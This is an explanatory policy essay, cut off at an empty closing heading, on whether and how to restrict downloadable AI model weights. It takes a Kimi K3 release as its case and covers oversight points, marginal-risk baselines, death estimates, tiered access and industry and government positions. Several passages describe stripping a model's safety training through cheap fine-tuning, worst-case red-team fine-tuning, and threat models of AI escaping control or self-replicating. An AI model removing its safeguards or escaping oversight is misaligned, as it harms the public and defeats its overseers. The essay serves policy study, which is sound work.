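# Governance options for controlling access to downloadable model weights

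## What it means to download a model, and who can see it used

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so that anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. A hosted model stays on a provider's servers, and people reach it through an app or a programming interface (API). Claude and the main GPT models are hosted; Llama, Qwen, GLM and Kimi are families of open-weight models. The abilities that make a model useful to a programmer or a biologist can also help someone who wants to break into a network or make a weapon, and when a person runs downloaded weights, no company or government sees their questions. People therefore disagree about whether governments, developers or the websites that distribute weights should control who obtains the most capable models, and whether they can.

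During training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, step by step until the model predicts its training text well. The weights are then stored in ordinary files. A program can load them, combine them with the user's text and compute a reply without contacting the developer. AI Central's newsletter article *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* explains that most developers who publish weights don't release the training data and code. The public can therefore use the model but lacks the materials to reproduce it.

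Whoever holds the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, which changes the weights and so the model's behavior. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and someone who downloads the model can use it to remove those refusals. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. It can adapt a general-purpose model in hours on one high-end graphics processor (GPU), according to AI Central, provided the model fits on it.

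Developers can keep a model for internal use, offer it through an app, open an API to programmers, let API customers fine-tune it on the provider's servers, offer a gated download (applicants must accept terms, identify themselves or get approval), or post the weights for anyone to download. A few projects, such as OLMo from the research institute AI2, also publish the training data and code. Some developers use staged release, which gives access to successively wider groups with a check before each step.

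Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, draws the critical line at the point where weights become public. Until then, a developer can update its filters, watch how people use the model, cut off a customer or shut the system down. Afterwards, it can do none of these things to copies that other people hold. With a gated download, the developer knows who received a copy and may be able to sue a recipient who breaks the terms, but it cannot see the copy in use or switch it off.

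### Kimi K3, from launch to private use

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released a hosted version of its model Kimi K3 to the public on 16 July 2026. On its launch page, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company promised the full weights by 27 July. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) that they appeared that day on Hugging Face, a website where developers post models for others to download.

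The model card that accompanies the files, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, confirms that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights). The model uses 104 billion of them for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. Nearly every layer of the network contains 896 parallel blocks, called experts, and a router picks 16 of them for each token. This reduces the amount of calculation but not the memory required, because the next token may need different experts, so all of them must be available. At four bits each, 2.8 trillion parameters come to about 1.4 terabytes, and the actual files take up 1.56 terabytes.

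Kimi K3's licence does little to limit who uses the model. Moonshot AI lets anyone run, copy, modify, fine-tune and redistribute it free of charge. A company that sells access to models as a service must sign a separate agreement before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have combined revenue of more than $20 million over any 12 months. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name Kimi K3. Neither condition applies to internal use. Users must obey applicable law, but the licence doesn't list forbidden purposes or require users to identify themselves. The commercial terms protect Moonshot's income from large cloud companies. As the blog Interconnected pointed out on the day of release, a private person with enough computing power can run the model without dealing with Moonshot.

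Hardware is the more serious obstacle. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators (processors for AI work) in a single system for efficiency, but K3 can run on fewer. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the open-source project vLLM, which makes a program for running models, lists eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs or eight AMD MI355X GPUs as the easiest set-up, and sixteen GPUs as the minimum for NVIDIA's B200. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) announced two programs that were ready on launch day, one for running K3 and one for altering it through further training.

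Few people own such machines, but many can rent them. Hyperstack, a cloud company, reports that it ran K3 on 32 of NVIDIA's older H100 GPUs for $64 an hour, and that the model was answering eleven minutes after the software started. This is a vendor's account of a single run on its own product. If the report is accurate, a day of private access costs about $1,500, which would deter the curious but not a small group with some money and a competent engineer.

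Everyone else can use K3 hosted by Moonshot or another firm such as NVIDIA, which offers it under its own trial terms. The same weights can run on a server where a provider logs and filters every request, or on a private machine where nobody does.

### Who can see, refuse or stop a user

Web search belongs in the comparison because it is the tool that most people would otherwise use to look for dangerous information.

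| | Web search | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the query? | The search company; the websites that the user opens see the visit | The provider, and any reseller in between | Only whoever runs the machine |
| Who can refuse it? | The search company can withhold results, and websites can take pages down | The provider, through filters and through refusals that it trains into the model | No outside party; the model may refuse, but the user can remove that behaviour |
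| Can anyone identify the user? | Often, from an account or network address, unless the user hides both | Usually, from an account and payment details; some providers check identity documents | Not from the use itself; a gated download or a rental contract may leave a name |
| Can anyone withdraw access? | In part: a company can block an account or address, but rival engines and the pages themselves remain | Yes: the provider can close an account or retire the model | No: existing copies keep working |
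| Can the user alter the tool? | No | Only through settings and fine-tuning that the provider offers | Yes, without limit |

When someone runs K3 on rented GPUs, the cloud company knows who pays, how many GPUs they use and for how long, but it does not ordinarily read what they type.

Seeing how a model is used also achieves less than the first row of the table suggests. A search company or a model provider sees the words of a query but has to guess the reason for it. A careful person with a harmful purpose can write a query that reads like a student's or an engineer's. The clearest advantage of a hosted model over downloaded weights may therefore be the provider's power, listed further down the table, to refuse requests, cut off users and keep its safeguards (the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help) in place.

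### Where someone could intervene

Between the training of a model and a physical harm there are six points at which a government or company could step in.

1. Training. A developer chooses what data the model learns from, and a government can restrict the sale of chips. White House officials have accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted NVIDIA hardware and of copying abilities from Anthropic's Fable model, accusations that Moonshot had not publicly answered when Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* appeared.
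2. The decision to release. Moonshot ran K3 on its own servers for eleven days before it published the weights, and could have stopped there. Unless a thief has already taken the weights, this is the last moment at which the developer controls every copy.
3. The hosting platform. Hugging Face can decline to carry a model, take it down, or put it behind a gate. Other platforms exist, and people who already have the files can pass them on.
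4. Rented computing power. A cloud company can run a know-your-customer check, which verifies who a customer is and sometimes what they intend. The size of K3 pushes most of its would-be private users towards such companies. A model that fits on a desktop machine does not.
5. Use. The provider of a hosted model can block a request or close an account. On private hardware, only the model's own refusals stand in the way.
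6. The purchase of physical materials. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences and check who is asking, two measures that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

A check on materials works whichever tool the buyer used to plan, whether a search engine, a hosted model or downloaded weights. Cyberattacks have no equivalent check, because the attacker needs only software and a connection. The last line of defence is the target's own security measures, such as multi-factor authentication and patching known flaws. Bengio and colleagues also caution that there is little concrete evidence of how well these outer defences work against harms that involve AI.

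### Marginal risk and the web-search baseline

Arguments about release usually depend on marginal risk, which is the danger a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. A model that repeats a textbook's account of a pathogen adds almost no risk if the textbook is online. Zhang takes the concept from a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues and adds the *International AI Safety Report*'s warning that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which researchers often struggle to establish.

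Web search became the usual baseline for practical reasons. Nearly everyone has it, so it represents what an ill-intentioned person could do without the model. Much of the information in a language model comes from public text, so the obvious alternative explanation for anything the model helps someone do is that they could have done it with search. Web search also suits experiments because researchers can give one group the internet and another group the internet plus a model, then measure the difference as uplift, the improvement in performance that the model brings.

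Web search has two weaknesses as a baseline. First, a search engine returns pages, whereas a recent model can carry out a task, and a description of an exploit is very different from an exploit that works. Second, search does not remain the best alternative for long. When K3 came out, people could already use hosted models and earlier open-weight ones, and K3 added less to those than to search. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, against 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model. ExploitBench is a Carnegie Mellon test in which models must build working attacks on 41 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Each release in a series can add little to the one before, even if together they add a great deal to web search, so anyone who calls a marginal risk small needs to state the baseline they are using.

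### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

If a closed model can already do something dangerous, the lag between closed and open models is roughly the time until anyone can download the same ability. Measurements on general tasks show this lag shrinking. Zhang quotes an earlier estimate of six months to a year from the research institute Epoch AI. By September 2026, Epoch estimated four months and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated 4.4, as Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported. Mozilla used data from METR, a nonprofit that scores models by how long humans take to do the tasks that the models complete half the time. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described its report as partly advocacy, but Epoch's estimate is close to Mozilla's.

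The engineer Sebastian Raschka measured the lag differently. He compared the date each open-weight model's weights appeared with the release date of the first publicly available closed model that scored as well or better on a fixed index. Most lags were between two and six months, and K3's was 95 days, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a second-hand summary of his work that covers releases up to December 2026. His method excludes closed models that developers withhold from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos because of its cyber abilities, so the lag behind the most capable systems in existence can be longer.

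Cyber skills show a similar trend, with a somewhat wider gap. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found open-weight models four to seven months behind frontier models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The lag was about seven months on simulated attacks against whole networks, but AISI is less confident in that figure because it comes from fewer scenarios.

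AISI's comparison did not include K3. In a multi-step attack scenario described in *Sovereign by necessity?*, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the scenario in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times. But the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. An attacker with an ordinary account would face those safeguards and may get less help than the scores suggest.

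The four-month figure also describes models that run on large servers. On Mozilla's chart of what different hardware can run, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single GPU scores 23 points below it. Tom's Hardware judges both gaps to be larger than four months, so people who can download K3 but cannot pay to run it have to use models that are considerably further behind.

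## The case for withholding the most capable weights

Supporters of withholding weights want developers to test each model for dangerous abilities before release and, above some level of ability, to keep the weights private. This is narrower than a ban on open-weight models, because developers could still publish less capable ones, and the public could use the withheld models through a provider's servers. Toh and Jain (2026) argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the more capable and autonomous a system is, and the more harm it could do, the fewer people should have unconditional access to it.

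Many developers already use capability thresholds, which are levels of tested ability that trigger stronger precautions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies. Their thresholds cover abilities such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks, automating AI research, and replicating autonomously, which means an AI system copies itself and keeps itself running without human help.

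### Why the decision has to come before release

Nobody can recall model weights once they are published. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. People discovered only after its release that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The official copy eventually came down, but other copies kept circulating.

The provider of a hosted model can act on misuse it discovers, and users who know they may be monitored may never attempt it. Anthropic found people using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. It banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. If those people had used a downloaded model, Anthropic would have had no accounts to find or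 close.

Safety tests also lose much of their value once other people can change the model. Toh and Jain cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing time, and the biosecurity group SecureBio cheaply did the same to a Llama 2 model that year. People can also merge a model with others or build it into an agent, a program that lets the model use tools and act over many steps. After a developer tests and releases one model, the public may therefore use hundreds of untested variants of it.

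Supporters of open weights largely accept these facts. Microsoft and NVIDIA signed a July 2026 letter defending open-weight models. Yet in joint guidance to businesses, they concede that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). Thinking Machines, which publishes its own models' weights, also describes release as irreversible in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026).

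The argument for withholding weights depends on two claims, that release is irreversible and that a very small number of users could cause enormous damage. Irreversibility isn't enough by itself, because a weak model can't be recalled either and does little harm. If a million people download a model and one of them uses it to start a pandemic, it doesn't help that the others behaved well. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* says that developers and government AI institutes now treat a major terrorist attack with AI help as a credible concern. The claim about enormous damage is strongest for contagious pathogens, because a single successful attack can spread around the world. Most cyberattacks do more limited damage, and software companies can fix the flaw afterwards.

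If both claims hold, the decision has to come before release. For K3, that meant within the eleven days before Moonshot published the weights. Liability for harm or mandatory insurance might make developers more careful, but any payment would come after a pandemic and could not undo it.

### An estimate of the deaths

Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, tried to estimate the harm from releasing model weights. He considered models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4 and said it couldn't rule out that the model had this capability. Greenblatt thought other companies already had such models or soon would.

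He estimated that open-weight models at this level would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, compared with a world where nobody publishes such weights and hosted models have good safeguards against helping with biological weapons. This figure is an average over many possible outcomes. In most years nobody would die, and in a very few years millions would.

Most of the expected deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. Greenblatt put the COVID death toll at about 30 million and the added chance at "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. A chance of exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, less than a third of his total.

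| Added chance of a COVID-scale pandemic, per year | Expected deaths per year | Cost at $1 million to $10 million per death |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33% (needed to reach Greenblatt's total) | 100,000 | $100 billion to $1 trillion |
| 0.1% (close to the chance he stated) | 30,000 | $30 billion to $300 billion |
| 0.01% (ten times smaller) | 3,000 | $3 billion to $30 billion |

Greenblatt didn't show how he got from his inputs to 100,000, but he noted that pandemic deaths have a heavy tail, meaning a few possible outcomes are far worse than the typical one. If the average toll were 100 million instead of 30 million, a 0.1 per cent chance would produce his total. He also thought that one widely reported attack might inspire others. Without these two considerations, his figures support something nearer 30,000.

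The size of the added chance matters because Greenblatt weighed the deaths against the economic benefits of openness. He valued each death at $1 million to $10 million to allow for the wider damage of a pandemic. At 100,000 deaths a year, publishing the weights would have to add 0.1 to 1 per cent to world economic output, beyond what the same models add when hosted, to offset the deaths. He doubted that it would. At 3,000 deaths, the required benefit falls to between 0.003 and 0.03 per cent, which open weights could plausibly provide. A tenfold cut in one uncertain input is therefore enough to put the economic case for withholding in doubt.

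Nobody has good data on that input, which depends mainly on how many people want to cause a pandemic and are at least slightly competent. One reader of the post thought 0.1 per cent was too low. Another recalled that the security writer Bruce Schneier once ran a contest for imaginary terrorist plots, which produced plenty of cheap and destructive ideas that real terrorists have not used. Greenblatt replied that his estimate already assumed few attackers, and that a handful of slightly competent attempts would be enough to reach it. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* criticises estimates of AI catastrophe in general for seeming more precise than they are, and urges readers to examine how the harm would happen. In this case an attacker would need to do laboratory work, and defences at that stage would change the figures. Greenblatt thought that much stricter screening of DNA orders,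 with serious customer checks, could remove most of the risk at this level of capability, though not once models can help to design new pathogens.

His total also compares a world with these open-weight models to a world with none. A company that withholds its model prevents all of those deaths only if no other developer publishes something similar. Otherwise it prevents only the deaths that would have occurred before the next such release, plus any additional deaths its own model would have caused after that.

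Despite his estimate, Greenblatt didn't think that people worried about larger AI risks should campaign against publishing weights at this level. He worried most that far more powerful AI systems might escape human control, and he thought open weights would make that less likely. With the weights, researchers outside the big companies can fine-tune a model freely, study its internal workings and use versions that don't refuse requests. Open release also shows the public what AI can do. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent and the expected death toll, from takeover and other causes, at perhaps 20 per cent of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. On those numbers, a year of open releases would make up for 100,000 deaths if it reduced the danger by just one part in 16,000. No one can measure an effect that small, so his conclusion depends on his judgement of the value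 of outside research.

One reader questioned that value, writing that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with versions of 8 billion or 32 billion parameters. Someone pointed out in reply that researchers did use a Llama model with 70 billion. If most of this research needs only small or medium-sized models, developers could withhold the largest ones without hindering the research much.

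Greenblatt expected open weights to become harmful at higher levels of capability, such as when models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, replicate autonomously, or significantly accelerate research on biological weapons. His disagreement with those who would withhold weights earlier is therefore about where to put the threshold. He doubted that stopping even these later releases would take much campaigning, because he guessed that large companies and governments would no longer want to publish such models.

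### Who would set and test the threshold

Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access, which independent bodies would administer.

- Tier 1, for learning, covers small models of deliberately limited ability. Developers could publish the weights, and people could use them anonymously.
- Tier 2, for exploration, covers models for research and business. Some would have open weights; the more capable ones would require users to register and identify themselves.
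- Tier 3, for systems at or near the frontier, has no public downloads. Vetted organisations would get access through a hosted service or a formal agreement, with logs of their use and the possibility of losing access.

An assessor would score each system on its capability, its autonomy, the danger of the field where it would be used, and its declared purpose and safety record. The system would go in the highest tier that any score indicates, so a developer couldn't get a dangerous model into Tier 1 by calling it a teaching tool. When choosing between Tier 2 and Tier 3, the assessor should rely more on tests for dangerous capabilities than on general benchmarks or training compute. For open-weight releases, the important safety test is whether the safeguards survive attempts to remove them by fine-tuning. A model that fails this test could move up a tier until its developer produces better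 evidence.

Toh and Jain consider three ways to assign the tiers. Developers could do it themselves, as they do now, which is quick but leaves nobody to check their work. Legislators could set thresholds by statute, which carries authority but is slow and crude. Toh and Jain prefer to have independent evaluators, such as national AI safety institutes, certify each model by using published tests and auditing the developer's own evidence. An international standards body would publish the criteria, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force does for the internet's technical rules.

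Toh and Jain leave the hardest part of the proposal unfinished, because they give no test score at which a model moves from Tier 2 to Tier 3. They also describe Tier 3 partly by what a system can do and partly by how close it is to the frontier, and these will diverge. A model at the frontier today will be well behind it in two years but just as able to help with a weapon. Autonomy is also difficult to score, because it depends partly on the software around the model, which anyone who downloads the weights can write.

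The evaluators would also need developers' cooperation. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety test results for only 3.6 per cent of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies, as the Bulgarian news site Actualno reported in *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. Toh and Jain admit that testing is a young science, that weights leak, and that some developers in some countries will publish regardless. They claim only that tiers would make the spread of frontier weights rarer and more expensive. They also accept that restricting access concentrates powerful AI in fewer hands, and hope to limit this by keeping Tier 2 broad.

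### Amodei's alternative: test everything, ban nothing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a statement on open-weight models on 27 July 2026, the day K3's weights appeared. US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese ones, and dozens of technology companies had signed the letter defending open weights. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good".

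He agreed that open weights may carry more risk of misuse than hosted models, because developers can't easily monitor or guard them and can't withdraw them. But a ban on business use would miss the people he worried about, who are unlikely to be running legitimate American companies. He asked instead for mandatory pre-release testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. (Alignment risks arise when a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.) He also wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

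Unlike those who argue for withholding weights, Amodei would test whether open models add risk, and whether developers can reduce it, before anyone decides to restrict them. He doubted the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years to deliver. He also thought that testing would have to be global to work, and that China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because it too has an interest in doing so.

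The statement doesn't specify what should happen to a model that fails. If the developer couldn't publish the model's weights, Amodei's policy would amount to withholding the most dangerous models. If the developer only had to disclose the results, it could still publish the weights.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells access to hosted models, which compete with free downloads. Limits on chip sales would slow its Chinese rivals, and a crackdown on distillation would make its models harder to copy. A rich company can also bear testing costs more easily, although Amodei supported exempting less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused the company of using safety to protect its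 business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but denied that this had ever been his aim.

Google and OpenAI, Anthropic's main rivals in hosted models, did sign the letter. NVIDIA, whose chief executive led it, sells the chips needed to run downloaded models, so both sides have commercial interests. Those interests are a reason to check Amodei's predictions about attack and defence especially carefully. His claim that nobody can withdraw published weights needs less scrutiny, because companies that profit from open weights say the same.

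### Whether thresholds are arbitrary

Critics of thresholds object that they are arbitrary and only ever get tighter. Both complaints have some basis. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer of open-weight models, published a policy in December 2026 with "red lines" for unacceptable risk, which by the company's own account rest mainly on expert judgement. Officials face pressure to tighten thresholds because they are likely to be blamed for allowing a disastrous release, while few people will notice a useful model that never came out.

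Developers can make thresholds less arbitrary by tying them to tests that a model could pass or fail. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI tried to make its open-weight model gpt-oss as dangerous as possible before releasing it in August 2025. Researchers fine-tuned the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and on hacking challenges. Even then it performed worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" level for biological risk. Choosing that level required judgement, but OpenAI had defined it beforehand, and a stronger result would have counted against release.

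Thresholds can also loosen. DeepSeek compares each new model with existing ones in four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that DeepSeek can release a model weaker than the best open-weight model in an area after the ordinary safety assessment. One that equals or beats that model needs further analysis and approval from an internal ethics committee. If it also reaches the level of the best hosted models, DeepSeek will publish the weights only if tests show a sufficient margin of safety below its red line. DeepSeek runs all these tests without the filters that protect its hosted service, since those filters don't come with the downloaded weights.

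As open-weight models improve, DeepSeek can publish stronger models without the extra steps. This answers the complaint about constant tightening, but it can make the rules too loose. If one careless developer publishes a dangerous model, the first threshold rises, and DeepSeek can treat a slightly weaker model as routine, provided it passes the ordinary assessment.

An expiry date would avoid this. A regulator could, for example, withhold a model's weights for a year, after which the restriction would lapse unless new tests showed that the danger remained. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* describes a related arrangement in which AI companies would get legal permission to cooperate on security and, in return, would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule once the models had passed independent risk evaluations. Thinking Machines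 considers both what a model can do and whether society is ready for it, so a model that is too dangerous to publish now might become acceptable as defences improve.

Expiry dates are consistent with the argument that release is irreversible, because a regulator who withholds weights for too long can still release them. They would probably work better for cyber risks than for biological ones. Software companies can fix the flaws a model can find, often within months. A model that can guide someone through making a pathogen will be just as capable when the restriction comes up for renewal, and the tests will produce the same result unless DNA screening or other defences have improved.

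## The case for publishing weights and watching for harm

People who favour publication would let developers publish weights by default, prosecute people who use them to do harm, and control the physical materials that an attacker needs. They would block a release only on evidence of serious marginal risk. For example, if better screening of DNA orders would make a dangerous model safe to publish, a government could improve the screening instead of restricting the model. Supporters of publication apply this reasoning to most of the risks.

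Buytaert (2026), who founded the widely used open-source website software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* that responsibility for harm belongs to whoever could still have prevented it. A model's developer controls training, testing and the decision to release. A platform such as Hugging Face controls the checks on uploaded files. A company that builds a product on the model decides which data and tools the model can reach, and whether a person must approve its actions. Users control whether they deliberately misuse the model. Buytaert compares this to road safety, where governments test drivers, license the bars that serve them alcohol, and set standards for car makers.

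He accepts that nobody can undo a release, and he would let a government block one if it had clear evidence that two conditions were met. First, the release would have to make catastrophic harm, such as mass deaths, much easier than closed models and other existing tools already make it. Second, blocking it would have to reduce the danger rather than send people to another country or website for the same thing. By July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, though he thought one eventually would.

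Both camps would therefore block some releases, and they differ mainly over who has to prove what. Those who would withhold weights want the developer to show that a model is safe enough, while Buytaert wants the government to show that it is dangerous. When test results are unclear, the weights stay private if the burden is on the developer and are published if it is on the government.

His condition that blocking must reduce the danger is hard to meet while several countries have capable developers. Each government can say that its own restriction would achieve little because the others haven't restricted anything, and then none of them acts.

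### Two tests of added danger

In 2023, researchers and think tanks argued over whether open models would help people make biological weapons, and critics of the evidence proposed two tests. The substitution test is whether people can get the same help elsewhere, such as from a search engine or a textbook. The blocker test is whether a lack of knowledge is what stops attackers, rather than a lack of something else, such as materials or laboratory skill. Under these tests, biological risk could justify restricting a model only if the model provided help that is hard to find elsewhere and that help removed a real obstacle.

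Much of the evidence at the time could not pass the substitution test because nobody had made the comparison it requires. In *Can Large Language Models Democratize Access to Dual-Use Biotechnology?*, students without scientific training asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named candidate viruses and described ways of obtaining them. But no comparison group used only web search, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbots had made any difference. Policy papers still cited the experiment as a sign that the chatbots had helped. Later trials have included a group limited to web search.

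The substitution test works well for a model that only repeats public information, but less well for one that saves effort. Anyone can learn to build a web application from free tutorials, but many more people will build one if a model writes the code. Similarly, a model could increase the number of people who build a weapon, even if the instructions are already public.

Supporters of the blocker test cite nuclear weapons as an example. Physics textbooks explain how a bomb works, but hardly anyone can get enriched uranium, so governments restrict the uranium rather than the textbooks. If acquiring the knowledge takes one day of a thousand-day project, a model that supplies all of it saves 0.1 per cent of the work.

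That calculation assumes that the attacker will eventually finish. Many attempts to make a biological weapon would fail, so the attacker's chance of success matters more than the time saved. Suppose, for illustration, that a plan has ten independent steps and a novice has a 50 per cent chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all ten is about 1 in 1,000. If a model raises the chance at every step to 60 per cent, the overall chance rises to about 1 in 165, roughly six times higher. A small improvement at each step can therefore greatly increase the overall chance of success.

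Suppose there were also an eleventh step, such as difficult laboratory work, at which only one person in a thousand succeeds and with which the model can't help. The model would still make success six times more likely, but the chance would rise only from about 1 in a million to 1 in 165,000. A hard physical step keeps the danger low, but the model still adds to it. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how many people try and how many would die if one succeeded, and as Greenblatt's estimate showed, nobody has good data on the number of attackers.

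The model may also help with laboratory work. Biologists rely on tacit knowledge, skill that is hard to put into words, such as how to hold a pipette. A model that troubleshoots failed experiments might replace some of the supervision a student gets from a teacher. In 2023, even researchers worried about AI and biology called the importance of tacit knowledge an open question.

The blocker test is much less reassuring for cyberattacks, where there are no physical materials to control. The main obstacles are lack of skill and lack of time, and a capable model reduces both, so anyone who favours publication has to rely on catching attackers and on defenders fixing flaws quickly.

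Under either test, it is unclear what a government should do when nobody has run the experiment. "No evidence of added danger" can mean that researchers looked carefully and found nothing, or that they never looked. A government that acts only on evidence therefore needs someone whose job is to collect it.

### The NTIA's plan to collect the evidence

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, proposed giving that job to the government. Its July 2024 report followed an executive order in which President Biden asked for policy advice on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. These are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public safety. Despite its title, the chapter *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* compares three options: restricting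 the weights, monitoring the risks while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA recommended monitoring, which has three steps.

1. Collect evidence. Officials gather information from developers, hosting platforms and independent auditors on both open and closed models. This includes the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful behaviour from a model. Officials also track signs of harm in the wider economy and society.
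2. Evaluate it. They compare the evidence with benchmarks and thresholds for each risk, and bring in agencies with specialist knowledge of weapons or cybersecurity.
3. Act if the evidence crosses a threshold. The possible restrictions range from compulsory staged release to a ban on wide distribution.

Monitoring lets the government keep the benefits of open weights while it hires staff and learns which risks are real. NTIA also thought monitoring would allow more precisely targeted rules. People make sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent, using models well below the 10 billion parameters at which NTIA's category of large models begins, so restricting that category would miss this harm. NTIA listed drawbacks too, including that the government would need a lot of money and expertise, small companies might struggle with reporting duties, and developers might have to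 reveal trade secrets.

Timing is a bigger difficulty. Evidence of misuse will arrive after the weights are public, when officials can restrict only later models. They could get earlier warning by testing hosted models, because open-weight models tend to reach similar scores about four months later. But four months is very little time for a government to run tests, agree on how to interpret the results and make a rule. With K3, it would have had only eleven days.

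President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, and there is no public sign that NTIA has since set thresholds or run the procedure it designed. Other agencies do some of this work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, evaluates models, including Chinese ones. An executive order of June 2026 directs agencies to develop classified benchmarks for the most capable models but expressly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing of releases, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. The government is therefore still collecting and evaluating evidence without the agreed thresholds that were supposed to trigger action.

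### The industry letter of July 2026

Technology companies made the broadest public case for open weights on 24 July 2026, three days before K3's weights appeared. That day, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared a letter on X from 25 companies and organisations. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives the full text and lists more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Meta, but not Anthropic.

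The signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training a model from scratch or paying top prices for every task. They say customers can also keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outside researchers can find flaws in open models, and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. They admit that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They ask the government to pay for computing power and shared testing tools, to avoid "premature restrictions", and to base protections on "real and demonstrated harms".

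Basing protections on demonstrated harm makes sense for fraud or abusive images, where a government can learn from the first cases. It is a poor rule for pandemics, because the first case would be the disaster itself. The letter doesn't say whether a failed safety test would count as demonstrated harm, and it gives no figures for the benefits it describes. It argues mainly against banning open weights, and Amodei also opposes a ban. He agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customer control, but he doubted that openness favours defenders and disputed their claim that it makes safeguards easier to develop.

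Many signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. NVIDIA benefits when many small developers need chips, as Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* points out. Meta's open Llama models undercut rivals without hurting its advertising business. Venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz invest in startups that can't afford the best hosted models, according to ComplexDiscovery. Together AI and Fireworks AI, which also signed, charge customers to run open-weight models for them.

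This explanation fits OpenAI and Google less well. When neither was among the first 25 signatories, The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* listed them, with Anthropic, among the companies with most to gain from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed within about a day. This could show that their support is sincere, but the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing anything, so they gave up little by signing.

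Two days before the letter, nearly 200 startups organised as the Little Tech Association made a similar appeal, asking the Trump administration not to cut off American access to Chinese open-weight models. They argued that a ban would raise their costs and strengthen a few dominant American suppliers. They have an obvious interest too, but as customers they are well placed to know what the alternatives would cost them.

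### What restrictions would cost researchers and customers

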